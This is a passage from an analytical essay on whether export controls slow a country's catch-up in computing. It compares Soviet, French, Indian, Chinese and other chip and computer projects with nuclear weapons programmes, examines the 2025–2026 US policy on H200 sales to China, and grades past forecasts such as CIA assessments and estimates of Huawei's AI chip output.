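*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, argues that the government wanted a commercial industry but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. Time reported that after nearly nine years the government approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the French subsidiary of an American company. CII had made computers for sale but hadn't become an independent rival to IBM.

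### What nuclear programmes add

Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) offers a larger comparison, covering 17 national nuclear weapons projects. It counts the years from each state's decision to build a bomb to its first successful test, or to the point where it gave up. For the few states that built a working weapon but never tested one, it uses the date they had the weapon.

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects had succeeded when Hymans wrote, after about 17 years on average, and Iran's was unresolved. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early projects succeeding would have been about 0.6%, so luck probably doesn't explain the drop in the success rate. The rise in the average time is less certain because it depends on only three countries: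 South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

The decline is surprising because nuclear knowledge had spread, and most of the later projects began in countries that already had a research reactor. Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists do careful, committed work when leaders respect their professional judgement, which is more likely in states with strong, rule-bound institutions. Rulers who govern through personal power, he says, tend to interfere and so delay their own projects. He tested the theory with detailed histories of Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, and with a statistical comparison based on an index of government capacity.

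In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), reviewers praised the book but questioned this explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union completed the second-fastest project of all, even though it had the kind of personal rule Hymans considers harmful. Hymans answers that Soviet leaders left their bomb scientists alone. If so, how leaders treat a particular project would matter more than the type of state.

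Gaurav Kampani argued that politicians interfered more in Mao Zedong's bomb project than in Saddam Hussein's, yet China succeeded and Iraq failed. Kampani credited China's success to its more professional scientific institutions. Someone who studied only Iraq could easily have blamed political interference for the failure.

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, reconstructs the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from archives and interviews, and reports that the two dictators mostly left their scientists alone and knew little about their progress. Both had weakened the state to protect their own power, so no institution could properly plan or review such a complicated project. Libya spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and produced nothing. Its staff left some equipment in the boxes because they feared the unsteady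 electricity supply would break it.

In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline. An excerpt from Braut-Hegghammer's book in The Page 99 Test (2016) describes a meeting at which one of them asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, but nobody did.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about what happened after Saddam put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge of the project. According to Kampani's review, Hymans treats Kamil's appointment as the start of harmful meddling and thinks Iraq never came close to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer found that the project began to make progress around this time, partly because Kamil bought equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait.

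Political interference therefore seems to be an unreliable predictor of delay. A better warning sign may be that bad news doesn't reach the people who control the money. East Germany's leaders, for example, received a flattering account of the 64-kilobit chip while the factory still couldn't make it reliably.

States also gave up for reasons unrelated to ability. Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil had less need for a bomb as its security improved. Neither Saddam nor Muammar Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer.

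### A bomb is a fixed target

The nuclear comparison is much less useful for judging whether a country can reach the frontier in computing. A bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima can still destroy a city, so a state that takes 29 years to build one gets most of what it wanted. A computer project that only matches the best machine available when it began ends up behind, because the frontier has moved. If the performance of the best machines doubles every two years, such a project finishes about 11 times behind if it takes seven years and about 360 times behind if it takes 17.

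To close a gap in computing, the follower has to improve faster than the leader for a long time. Suppose a country's chips are a quarter as fast as the best. If the best chips improve by 40% a year and the country's chips by 60%, catching up takes more than ten years.

Nuclear weapons projects also need to produce far less. A few bombs can deter an enemy, but a frontier AI model needs tens of thousands of chips. Hymans usually counts a project as successful after one test, which is only a demonstration. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about managing a difficult project than about producing in volume or reaching parity.

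### How far did each project get?

The table sorts the main computing cases by the highest grade of catch-up they reached. It leaves out the Hanxin processor, HSMC and the Yerevan memory plant because technology denial wasn't the main obstacle in any of them.

| Project | Highest grade reached | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet BESM-6 | Demonstration | About 350 built in 20 years |
| Soviet-bloc Ryad computers | Between demonstration and volume production | Far below planned output, 7–8 years behind IBM |
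| Soviet Elbrus-1 | Demonstration | Still no match for the Cray-1 in 1985 |
| Soviet 64-kilobit memory chip | Demonstration | First exports to East Germany eight years after the claimed date |
| East German megabit chip | Demonstration, of disputed origin | Cost about 100 times the Western price |
| French Plan Calcul | Probably volume production | Mid-range machines, heavy state support |
| Indian PARAM | Demonstration | Imported chips, slower than American machines |
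| Sunway TaihuLight | Demonstration at frontier speed | Weak memory, unknown chip cost |
| Fujian Jinhua's DRAM | None when denial began | Stalled without American technology |
| Huawei's 7 nm phone chip | Volume production | About five years behind, imported machines |
| YMTC and CXMT memory chips | Volume production | Smaller than the largest foreign rivals |

These cases fit the hypothesis that denied states often reach demonstration, sometimes volume production and rarely parity. Every project except Fujian Jinhua's reached at least a demonstration. Three of the eleven entries reached volume production, Ryad came part of the way, and none reached parity.

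The first of these results is probably too favourable, because projects that never produce a working machine leave fewer records and attract fewer historians. A base rate taken from the table would have the same bias. The pressure on the projects also varied widely, from Fujian Jinhua, which lost technology it couldn't replace, to Plan Calcul, which began as the United States was lifting most of its ban.

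TaihuLight comes closest to a counterexample. It was the fastest computer in the world, and each of its processors was about as fast as Intel's comparable chip. But parity also requires equal output, and China had built one machine while Intel was selling chips worldwide. The Soviet atomic bomb is a clearer exception, though outside computing. The Soviet Union built it in four years, but the project had a fixed target and could ignore the cost.

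### What the successes had in common

PARAM, TaihuLight and Huawei's phone chip shared several features, including a narrow goal, but the failures had some of these features too. C-DAC had to reach a set speed with PARAM by a set date, while Plan Calcul was meant to create a whole industry. East Germany's megabit chip was also a narrow goal, but the Soviet bloc couldn't supply all the equipment needed to make it. C-DAC chose a target its engineers could reach with parts they could buy.

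Experts ran the successful projects. C-DAC had a strong technical director, and the centre behind TaihuLight had already built a large machine with the previous version of its chip. HSMC's founder, by contrast, had only primary schooling. East Germany also had expert engineers, but its leaders committed them to a product the country couldn't make cheaply. Good engineers seem to be necessary, but they also need some influence over which goal is chosen.

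The successes differed more clearly from the failures in how demanding their users were. More than 20 universities, laboratories and companies developed programs for PARAM, and C-DAC trained over 200 scientists and engineers to use it. These users' work showed how far PARAM's real speed fell below its peak, which probably helped C-DAC see that it needed a faster processor. Huawei had to satisfy phone buyers who could choose another brand. But Robotron's customers in the Soviet bloc had few alternatives, and CII could rely on government orders.

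The clearest difference is that the makers of PARAM and Huawei's phone chip could still get the foreign parts or machines they depended on. C-DAC imported every chip for PARAM, and SMIC had lithography machines from ASML. The East Germans were still waiting for an ion implanter that had only reached Argentina. TaihuLight may be an exception, but its builders disclosed too little about how they made its chip for us to know.

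Access to foreign parts is also a sign that the denial was incomplete. PARAM's success showed that Indian engineers could connect processors and write software for them, but it was poor evidence that India could make the processors. A forecaster who uses an earlier successful project as a precedent should list the inputs that project bought abroad and check whether the new project can still buy them.

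## Does denial slow catch-up or speed it?

A complete embargo might have stopped both PARAM and Huawei's phone chip. The effect of partial denial is harder to judge, since India might never have set up C-DAC if it could easily have bought the Cray it wanted.

Supporters of export controls argue that denial widens the gap by taking away tools and parts and raising costs. Critics argue that denial gives domestic producers a guaranteed market. They say customers who can't buy the foreign product have to use the domestic one, report its faults and write software for it, so the denied country becomes a serious rival sooner. It's also possible that denial makes little difference, because domestic conditions decide the outcome.

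Much depends on which goods the leading states deny. A ban on selling finished chips removes the home producer's competitors, while a ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how much that producer can make. As a rough rule for any year,

domestic output = the smaller of (demand for domestic chips, capacity to make them)

Suppose a country's factories can make 500,000 AI chips a year, but customers want only 300,000 of them because they prefer imports. Cutting off imports could raise output to 500,000. If customers already want a million domestic chips, cutting off imports adds nothing to output that year. Higher prices could pay for new factories later, but only if someone will sell the tools to equip them.

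### How much of the Soviet lag came from controls?

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, argued that the Soviet Union's own obstacles to using foreign technology "dwarf" the effects of the strictest embargo the West could devise. In the 1970s the Soviets bought whole plants for industries such as chemicals and machine tools, and tried several times to copy what they had imported, with little success. Gustafson suspected that the imports had done harm by removing the pressure to reform.

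If so, an embargo might have helped Soviet industry by restoring the pressure. But Gustafson acknowledged that the evidence for this was anecdotal, and Soviet chipmakers had worked under an embargo for decades without catching up.

Gustafson made an exception for fields in which the Soviets were already skilled, including welding, heavy electrical equipment and much military technology. In these fields they learned quickly from foreigners, above all by working with them for long periods. For example, a rotating group of top Soviet engineers stayed at the American company Pullman while it worked on the foundry for a Soviet truck factory. Gustafson therefore thought controls on this kind of training made most sense against a capable buyer, though even then they might only delay a buyer who could usually turn to other countries. In 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million of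 high-technology goods, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold it in advanced machinery.

China's chipmakers have mastered far more of their field than the Soviet chemical industry had, so by Gustafson's reasoning they have more to gain from foreign technology and more to lose without it. This makes the study an awkward precedent for critics of today's controls. Gustafson also couldn't say whether the Soviet computer industry had developed its own skills while following Western designs because of Western restrictions or by Soviet choice.

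The United States relaxed its export controls on the Soviet Union in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the technology gap between the two countries didn't close in either period. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) compared these periods in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover History Lab. They concluded that the gap probably persisted mainly because of internal Soviet problems, such as poor absorption of foreign technology and weak links between research and industry.

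The comparison is useful because American policy changed while the Soviet system stayed much the same. But the United States relaxed its policy only partially, and the study doesn't measure the gap year by year, so it could miss a modest effect. A steady lag also means that the Soviets were improving about as quickly as a fast-moving leader, and they might have done better with free access to Western chipmaking equipment.

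Soviet history gives good reason to doubt that export controls were the main cause of the lag, but it can't show that they had no effect. They could still be decisive at a particular bottleneck, such as East Germany's lack of an ion implanter.

### Countries that could buy what they needed

Projects that faced no foreign denial provide a rough control group. From 1976 to 1980, Japan's trade ministry and five computer companies ran the VLSI (very large-scale integration) project. It cost about 70 billion yen, and the government paid less than half. Researchers from rival firms worked together on common problems such as lithography, then the firms competed to sell their own memory chips. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken the Americans in DRAM. Japan had long protected its computer makers but was opening the market under American pressure when the project began.

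The same ministry launched the Fifth Generation programme in 1982 with many of the same companies. They wanted to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by rules of logic. After ten years they had working machines but few customers, partly because ordinary processors had improved so quickly. The programme fell short even though Japan could buy foreign technology and had some of the world's best chipmakers.

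Taiwan and South Korea started much further behind. In 1976 a Taiwanese state institute licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA, which also trained the institute's engineers. TSMC grew out of the institute in 1987, with money and technology from the Dutch company Philips. Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit DRAM memory chip from the American firm Micron in 1983, lost money for years, and led the world in DRAM by the early 1990s. Both companies sold mainly to foreign customers, who could easily have bought from someone else.

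Brazil comes closest to a pure test of the guaranteed market. Foreign companies were eager to sell computers there, but the government began reserving part of the market for domestic firms in the late 1970s and put the policy into law in 1984. Brazilian firms won a large share of the market and became good at automating banks. But their computers often cost at least twice the international price, smuggling was widespread, and the government ended the policy in the early 1990s.

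A guaranteed market evidently isn't enough for an industry to catch up. Gustafson warned that giving an industry priority without putting pressure on it produces something like the subsidised royal manufactures of the past. The stronger Soviet industries also had competing design teams, clear measures of performance or demanding users. China has better prospects than Brazil had, because its market is much larger and several chip designers compete for it.

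The table below combines these cases with the eleven denied projects already compared. A project counts as a success if it reached volume production, except that Brazil counts as a failure because the many computers it made were so expensive.

| | Reached volume production | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | Plan Calcul (borderline), Huawei's 7 nm phone chip, YMTC and CXMT | BESM-6, Ryad (borderline), Elbrus-1, Soviet 64-kilobit chip, East German megabit chip, PARAM, TaihuLight, Fujian Jinhua |
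| Not denied | Japan's VLSI project, Taiwan, South Korea | Fifth Generation, Brazil |

Three of the eleven denied projects succeeded (27%), compared with three of the five others (60%). If denial made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the 16 cases, the undenied group would do at least this well about 24% of the time. None of the denied projects reached parity, while three of the others (Japan, Taiwan and South Korea) did. Chance would produce that result about 2% of the time.

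These percentages depend heavily on which cases the table includes and how strictly one judges them. Ryad and Plan Calcul are borderline. The Soviet bloc built thousands of Ryads, though far fewer than planned, and Plan Calcul produced computers for sale but no independent rival to IBM. Counting both as successes would raise the denied group's success rate to 36%, and counting neither would cut it to 18%. The table also omits the Hanxin processor, HSMC and the Yerevan memory plant, which failed without denial as their main obstacle. Adding them cuts the undenied success rate to 38% and raises the 2% figure to about 6%. Many other undenied failures have probably been forgotten, whereas successes such as TSMC are well known.

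Also, the leading states mostly denied technology to communist rivals, whose planned economies might have failed to catch up anyway. And Taiwan needed decades to reach the frontier, so it's too early to call the Chinese projects failures. The table shows that denied projects can reach volume production and that open access doesn't guarantee success, but it can't show how much difference denial makes.

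### The dispute over AI chips

McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country short of chips falls behind quickly. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

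McGuire also treats Huawei's limited output as evidence that the controls work. That output does suggest that the controls on chipmaking tools are holding back production. But without any controls, Huawei would probably still order its chips from TSMC, and SMIC would lack its most important customer for advanced chips. China would then have more computing power and perhaps a weaker domestic industry.

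Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is more worried about that industry. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A year earlier he had called the controls a failure that gave Chinese competitors more energy and more government support. Huang has an obvious interest in this conclusion because Nvidia would profit from sales to China, but he could still be right.

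Levin and colleagues doubt the value of broad controls for a different reason. They expect the way China organises research to limit its progress more than any trade restriction would. They would keep a short list of controls that allies enforce together. They published in April 2023, a few months before Huawei's 7 nm phone went on sale. Chinese progress since then has weakened their comparison with the Soviet Union and strengthened Gustafson's case for controlling technology that a capable buyer can absorb.

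McGuire and Huang could both be right, because denial may reduce a country's computing power now and increase its own production later. Suppose a country makes 1 unit of computing power a year and imports 10, and both amounts grow by 50% a year. If denial stops the imports but makes home production double every year, annual supply takes just over eight years to reach the level it would have had with trade. If denial raises home growth only from 50% to 60%, reaching that level takes 37 years. The lost imports therefore matter most to someone who thinks the next five years of AI will be decisive, while someone thinking about 2040 has more reason to care about the growth rate.

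### How Chinese companies have responded

The evidence that companies changed suppliers is stronger than the evidence that they innovated faster. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2024 found that after export controls hit a Chinese customer, its American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, even ones the controls didn't target. That gives Chinese suppliers more potential customers than the official lists suggest, but it doesn't show that they made good replacements.

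Levin and colleagues report that licence applications for exports to China rose from 3,747 in 2020 to 5,923 in 2021, and their value rose from $106 billion to $545 billion. Actual US exports to China were only $151 billion in 2021, so most of that value can't represent real purchases. Chinese companies may have been trying to secure supplies before the rules tightened further, or more of their ordinary orders may have needed a licence.

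By 2026 large Chinese users were helping domestic chipmakers, as critics of US chip controls had predicted. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), a Korean news story based on China's state-run Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model on 8,192 Huawei chips and adapted both the model and the training system to them, which raised training speed by 15–30%. The delivery company Meituan trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and a Beijing institute wrote software that supports 35 types of chip from 21 manufacturers.

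The gains are still small compared with growth at the frontier. The computing power behind a frontier model grows 4.2-fold a year, or 30% in a little over two months. The founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI start-up, said in Shanghai that the shortage of computing power had been the greatest constraint on the company's latest model.

Reactions to the November 2026 US rule on rented computing power were also mixed. Shares in Chinese suppliers of AI chips, chipmaking equipment and packaging rose, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Investors evidently expected these suppliers to sell more, which they could do without making better chips. But Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. Even the analysts quoted in the Global Times article *US signals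 tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) said that tighter controls could both restrict advanced computing and speed the move to domestic chips.

### What happened when the United States allowed H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell there. Washington kept its controls on chipmaking tools, so the decision is a partial natural experiment in easing only the controls on finished chips.

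McGuire warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived:

| Reported figure | Chips |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for exports in 2026 | 3 million |
| AI chips on US licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 879,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |
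| H200s Beijing might approve in total, July | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s received by ByteDance and Tencent, August | about 20,000 |

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, though the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to support Chinese chipmakers. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Even ten companies with that many would together have had only about 3% of McGuire's three million.

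The estimate of the Hong Kong stockpile is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, when most of the shipments should have taken place. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, each chip cost $4,000, about a tenth of the per-chip price of an H200 server in mainland China a year earlier. Either the stockpile was much smaller or most of it wasn't counted in those sales.

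Nvidia then stopped the shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before and returned later that month. The Chinese sales had made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

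These events count against part of McGuire's analysis. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, probably meant to win access to better chips. Washington then offered the much better H200, and Beijing still held back most of the imports. The simpler explanation is that Beijing was willing to accept a shortage to protect its own chipmakers, though it may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). That would bring in American chips where domestic ones are weakest and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

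Huang's argument also looks weaker. If Beijing will protect the home market anyway, ending American denial won't simply give that market back to Nvidia. Chinese companies still wanted American chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allowed. With demand that strong, Chinese factory capacity probably limited domestic chip output more than a lack of customers did, so the controls on chipmaking tools affected that output more than the ban on finished chips did.

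The experiment lasted less than a year, and several things changed at once. The American arrangement added a 25% tariff, and Beijing's caution was partly a result of earlier denial, which had given it reason to fear losing its supply again. The halt in November made that fear look sensible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* predicts that American policy will fall between bargaining over controls and enforcing them strictly. If sales resume, a forecast of China's computing power will need separate estimates of how many chips Washington will license and how many Beijing will let in.

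## How accurate were past forecasts of catch-up?

McGuire's scenario of three million H200 exports was far above the number that reached China in 2026. Other predictions about denied actors have come much closer. Past predictions can help a forecaster decide how much to trust a new one, but only if they had deadlines and outcomes that people can check. They should also be more accurate than a simple guess that things will go on as before.

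### What the CIA predicted in 1985

The CIA's assessment of March 1985 measured the Soviet lag in each type of computer technology and also looked ahead. Its main predictions did fairly well:

| Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviets fall further behind through the 1980s | Probably true of memory chips, unclear for supercomputers | Mostly right |
| The US lead grows by one to three years by 1986 | Three years was impossible in the time left | Upper end wrong |
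| No Soviet supercomputer before 1985 | The first candidate arrived at about that time | About right, but hardly a forecast |
| A Soviet supercomputer probably within three years | The Elbrus-2 entered production in the mid-1980s | Right by the CIA's definition |
| No production of 256-kilobit memory chips until the late 1980s | Exports of 64-kilobit chips to East Germany began only in 1987 | Probably right |
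| About even odds of a breakthrough in a field such as optical computing or storage | No breakthrough that reduced the lag | Too high |

Memory chips give the best support for the first prediction. When Soviet 64-kilobit chips reached East Germany in 1987, Toshiba was already mass-producing chips with 16 times the capacity. The CIA's view didn't soften. *The Princeton Collection* (2001), a CIA index of declassified papers, lists one from August 1989 called "The Soviet Microelectronics Industry: Hitting a Technology Barrier".

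Supercomputers fit this pattern less well. Tech Monitor reported, some time after the Soviet Union broke up, that four Elbrus-3-1 machines existed and that their makers had measured more than 1 gigaflop. The American Cray-2 had passed that speed in 1985, so the Soviet lag at 1 gigaflop was probably six years or more. The earlier lag behind the Cray-1 was at least nine years. Judged by its best single machine, the Soviet Union may not have fallen further behind, although four machines are only a demonstration.

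The upper end of the predicted one-to-three-year increase in the lag by 1986 was impossible unless Soviet technology went backward, because a lag measured in years can't grow faster than time passes. The analysts used information up to 1 November 1984, so even if Soviet engineers had then stopped all work, the lag would have grown by only a little over two years by the end of 1986.

The prediction about 1985 carried almost no risk. Only two months of 1984 remained when the analysts stopped collecting information, and the deadline had passed by the time they published. They expected the first Soviet supercomputer to be the Elbrus-2, which its designers said would exceed 100 million operations per second. Their prediction that it would arrive within three years was bolder, because Soviet sources had mentioned the machine as early as 1977 and a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody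 had built one. That prediction came true, but the machine's arrival didn't satisfy Soviet leaders. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* reports that Mikhail Gorbachev called supercomputers a top priority in April 1987.

The Elbrus was one of several Soviet high-performance computing projects. *Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993) describes how such projects multiplied between 1978 and 1985, including one nicknamed the "Red Cray". With several teams at work, the chance that at least one would succeed was higher than any single project's record suggested.

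The CIA's weakest prediction was its even odds on a Soviet breakthrough in optical technology. Optical computers use light instead of electric signals, and optical storage reads and writes data with lasers. The analysts noted that the Soviets seemed to be investing heavily in both, but heavy research spending on East Germany's chips had produced poor results. In November 1989 the CIA was still writing about the "progress and prospects" of Soviet optical computing.

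The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecaster who gave the breakthrough a 10% chance would have scored 0.01 because it didn't happen, and 0.81 if it had. Even this grade is generous to the CIA in one respect, because its prediction had no deadline and didn't define a breakthrough, so a defender could have kept waiting for one.

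### How much skill did the CIA show?

The CIA had long been sceptical of Soviet computing. Its *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) called the industry "troubled and lagging" and estimated that it made about 800 computers in 1970, or 5% of American output. Its *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project to copy IBM's machines at least three years late and forecast no large-scale production for several years. This forecast was good, since output stayed far below the plan.

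The agency took a more favourable view of Soviet technology in general. A 1983 intelligence estimate in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* held that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies, but put them as much as 15 years behind in some important areas of computing. Anyone who applied the general trend to computers would have wrongly expected that gap to narrow too.

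*CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett, 2001) describes a long dispute over the agency's performance. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan charged that the CIA had overestimated Soviet strength and failed to foresee the collapse, while former officials replied that it had warned of the weakening economy throughout the 1980s. The computing forecasts mostly support the officials. Only the forecast that gave even odds of a breakthrough looks like the kind of mistake Moynihan alleged.

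Still, a much simpler forecast would have done nearly as well. Predicting that the next generation of Ryad computers would trail IBM's by as much as the first would have been roughly right, and it would have needed no secret intelligence. The CIA's analysts added most where they identified a specific weakness, such as disk drives, that a general trend wouldn't reveal.

### Planners' targets

Soviet planners greatly overestimated how many computers the country would produce, as the shortfall in Ryad computers showed. Slower plans weren't necessarily more reliable. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership adopted a programme to teach computer skills in schools. According to the CIA, it allowed five years for preparation and scheduled the main part for 1991 to 2000, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

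China's best-known targets come from Made in China 2025, a 2015 government industrial plan. It called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. These targets covered a much wider group of goods than chips, though commentators often treat them as chip targets. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country bought in 2020, measured by value. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6%, because foreign firms owned many of the factories.

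If the 40% target for 2020 applied to chips, China missed it, reaching only about 16%, or about 6% counting only Chinese-owned companies. Reaching 70% by 2025 would have required the 16% share to more than quadruple in five years. IC Insights expected it to reach about 19%.

A self-sufficiency target is hard to hit partly because it depends on demand as well as output:

self-sufficiency = domestic output ÷ domestic demand

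If domestic output doubles while demand grows by half, self-sufficiency rises by only a third, from 16% to about 21%. A country can therefore build many factories and still miss its target badly. Self-sufficiency can also rise without any factory making an extra chip, if foreign suppliers cut the country off and its purchases fall.

Planners have a better record with single technical goals than with large-scale output. In 2014 the Chinese government aimed for volume production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020, and SMIC started producing 14 nm chips in late 2019. East Germany finished its 256-kilobit prototype a year ahead of plan, and India's PARAM reached its gigaflop target on schedule. A government can put its best engineers on one chip or machine, but large output also depends on suppliers, yields and customers, which are harder to control. Some planners missed both kinds of target, as HSMC's did.

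Outsiders have sometimes made the opposite mistake of underrating a technical advance. In July 2022 TechInsights reported a 7 nm chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine, and only 13 months later Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. It had been reasonable to doubt that SMIC could make phone processors so soon, because the mining chip was small and simple. But TSMC had started mass-producing 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV lithography, so SMIC's older machines didn't rule out its doing the same.

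### How many AI chips did Huawei make in 2025?

Forecasts of Huawei's output give numbers and dates, but some count finished chips and others count dies. The company's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies, while the older 910B contains one. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put that year's output at 805,000 finished chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, Huawei needed about 1.46 million dies. A forecast of dies can therefore be nearly twice as high as a forecast of finished chips even when both assume the same production.

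TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made many of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it made more than 2.9 million for Huawei, in breach of US export controls. The 507,000 Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, would have used at most about 760,000 dies, and the chips shipped over the two years together no more than about 2.2 million. Ignoring losses in packaging, TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend chip in both years, with several hundred thousand left over.

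The US Commerce Department's forecast is hard to score because it is unclear which chips it covered. McGuire writes that in June 2025 the department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. That was too low by a factor of about four if it meant all the chips Huawei would finish, but it could have been right if it meant only chips with logic dies from Chinese factories. Patel and colleagues compared a reported figure of 200,000 with their own total and called the reported figure "significantly off the mark".

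A confusion over SemiAnalysis's estimates also affected McGuire's forecast. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for that year. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and covers only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire then chose 400,000 as the median case for 2025 and described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

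McGuire did include 800,000 as a deliberately high case, to test whether the argument for export controls would survive it. That was good practice, and it turned out to be the better estimate. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and a median of 1.5 million in 2026, foreign dies and memory included. The table uses these figures as the outcome and divides the larger number by the smaller to get the size of the error:

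| Forecast | Finished chips | Epoch AI's figure | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department for 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 4, if it counted all chips |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, for 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | 800,000 | 2–2.7 |
| Patel and colleagues for 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | 1.01 |
| McGuire's median for 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 |
| McGuire's high case for 2025 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 |
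| McGuire's median for 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 |
| McGuire's high case for 2026 | 2 million | 1.5 million | 1.3 |

Excluding the high case, the four forecasts for 2025 missed by a factor of about two on average (geometric mean). All were made after the year had begun, and McGuire's appeared in December. The outcome is an estimate, because Huawei hasn't published a count. Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data, so their close agreement on 2025 may not be independent confirmation.

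### The 2026 forecasts

Patel and colleagues expected China to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, assuming no smuggling. They argued that SMIC could make enough logic dies but Huawei would run out of foreign HBM. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, and each Ascend 910C needs about eight.

The forecasters were nearly right about the bottleneck in Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use it, just below the forecast range of 250,000 to 300,000. But total output rose instead of falling. About 430,000 more chips use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

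The remaining 750,000 chips, half of the total, use a slower kind of memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei used the slower memory in a chip designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory, so slow memory limits it less. The analysts correctly identified the shortage but underestimated Huawei's ability to design around it.

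A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than McGuire's median or the expected fall. Huawei's output grew by 59% from 2024 to 2025 on SemiAnalysis's figures. The same growth in 2026 would have given about 1.28 million chips, within a factor of 1.2 of Epoch AI's estimate. One year's result could easily be luck, and the method would fail badly if a stockpile ran out with no replacement. But expert forecasts should have to outperform it before anyone gives them much weight.

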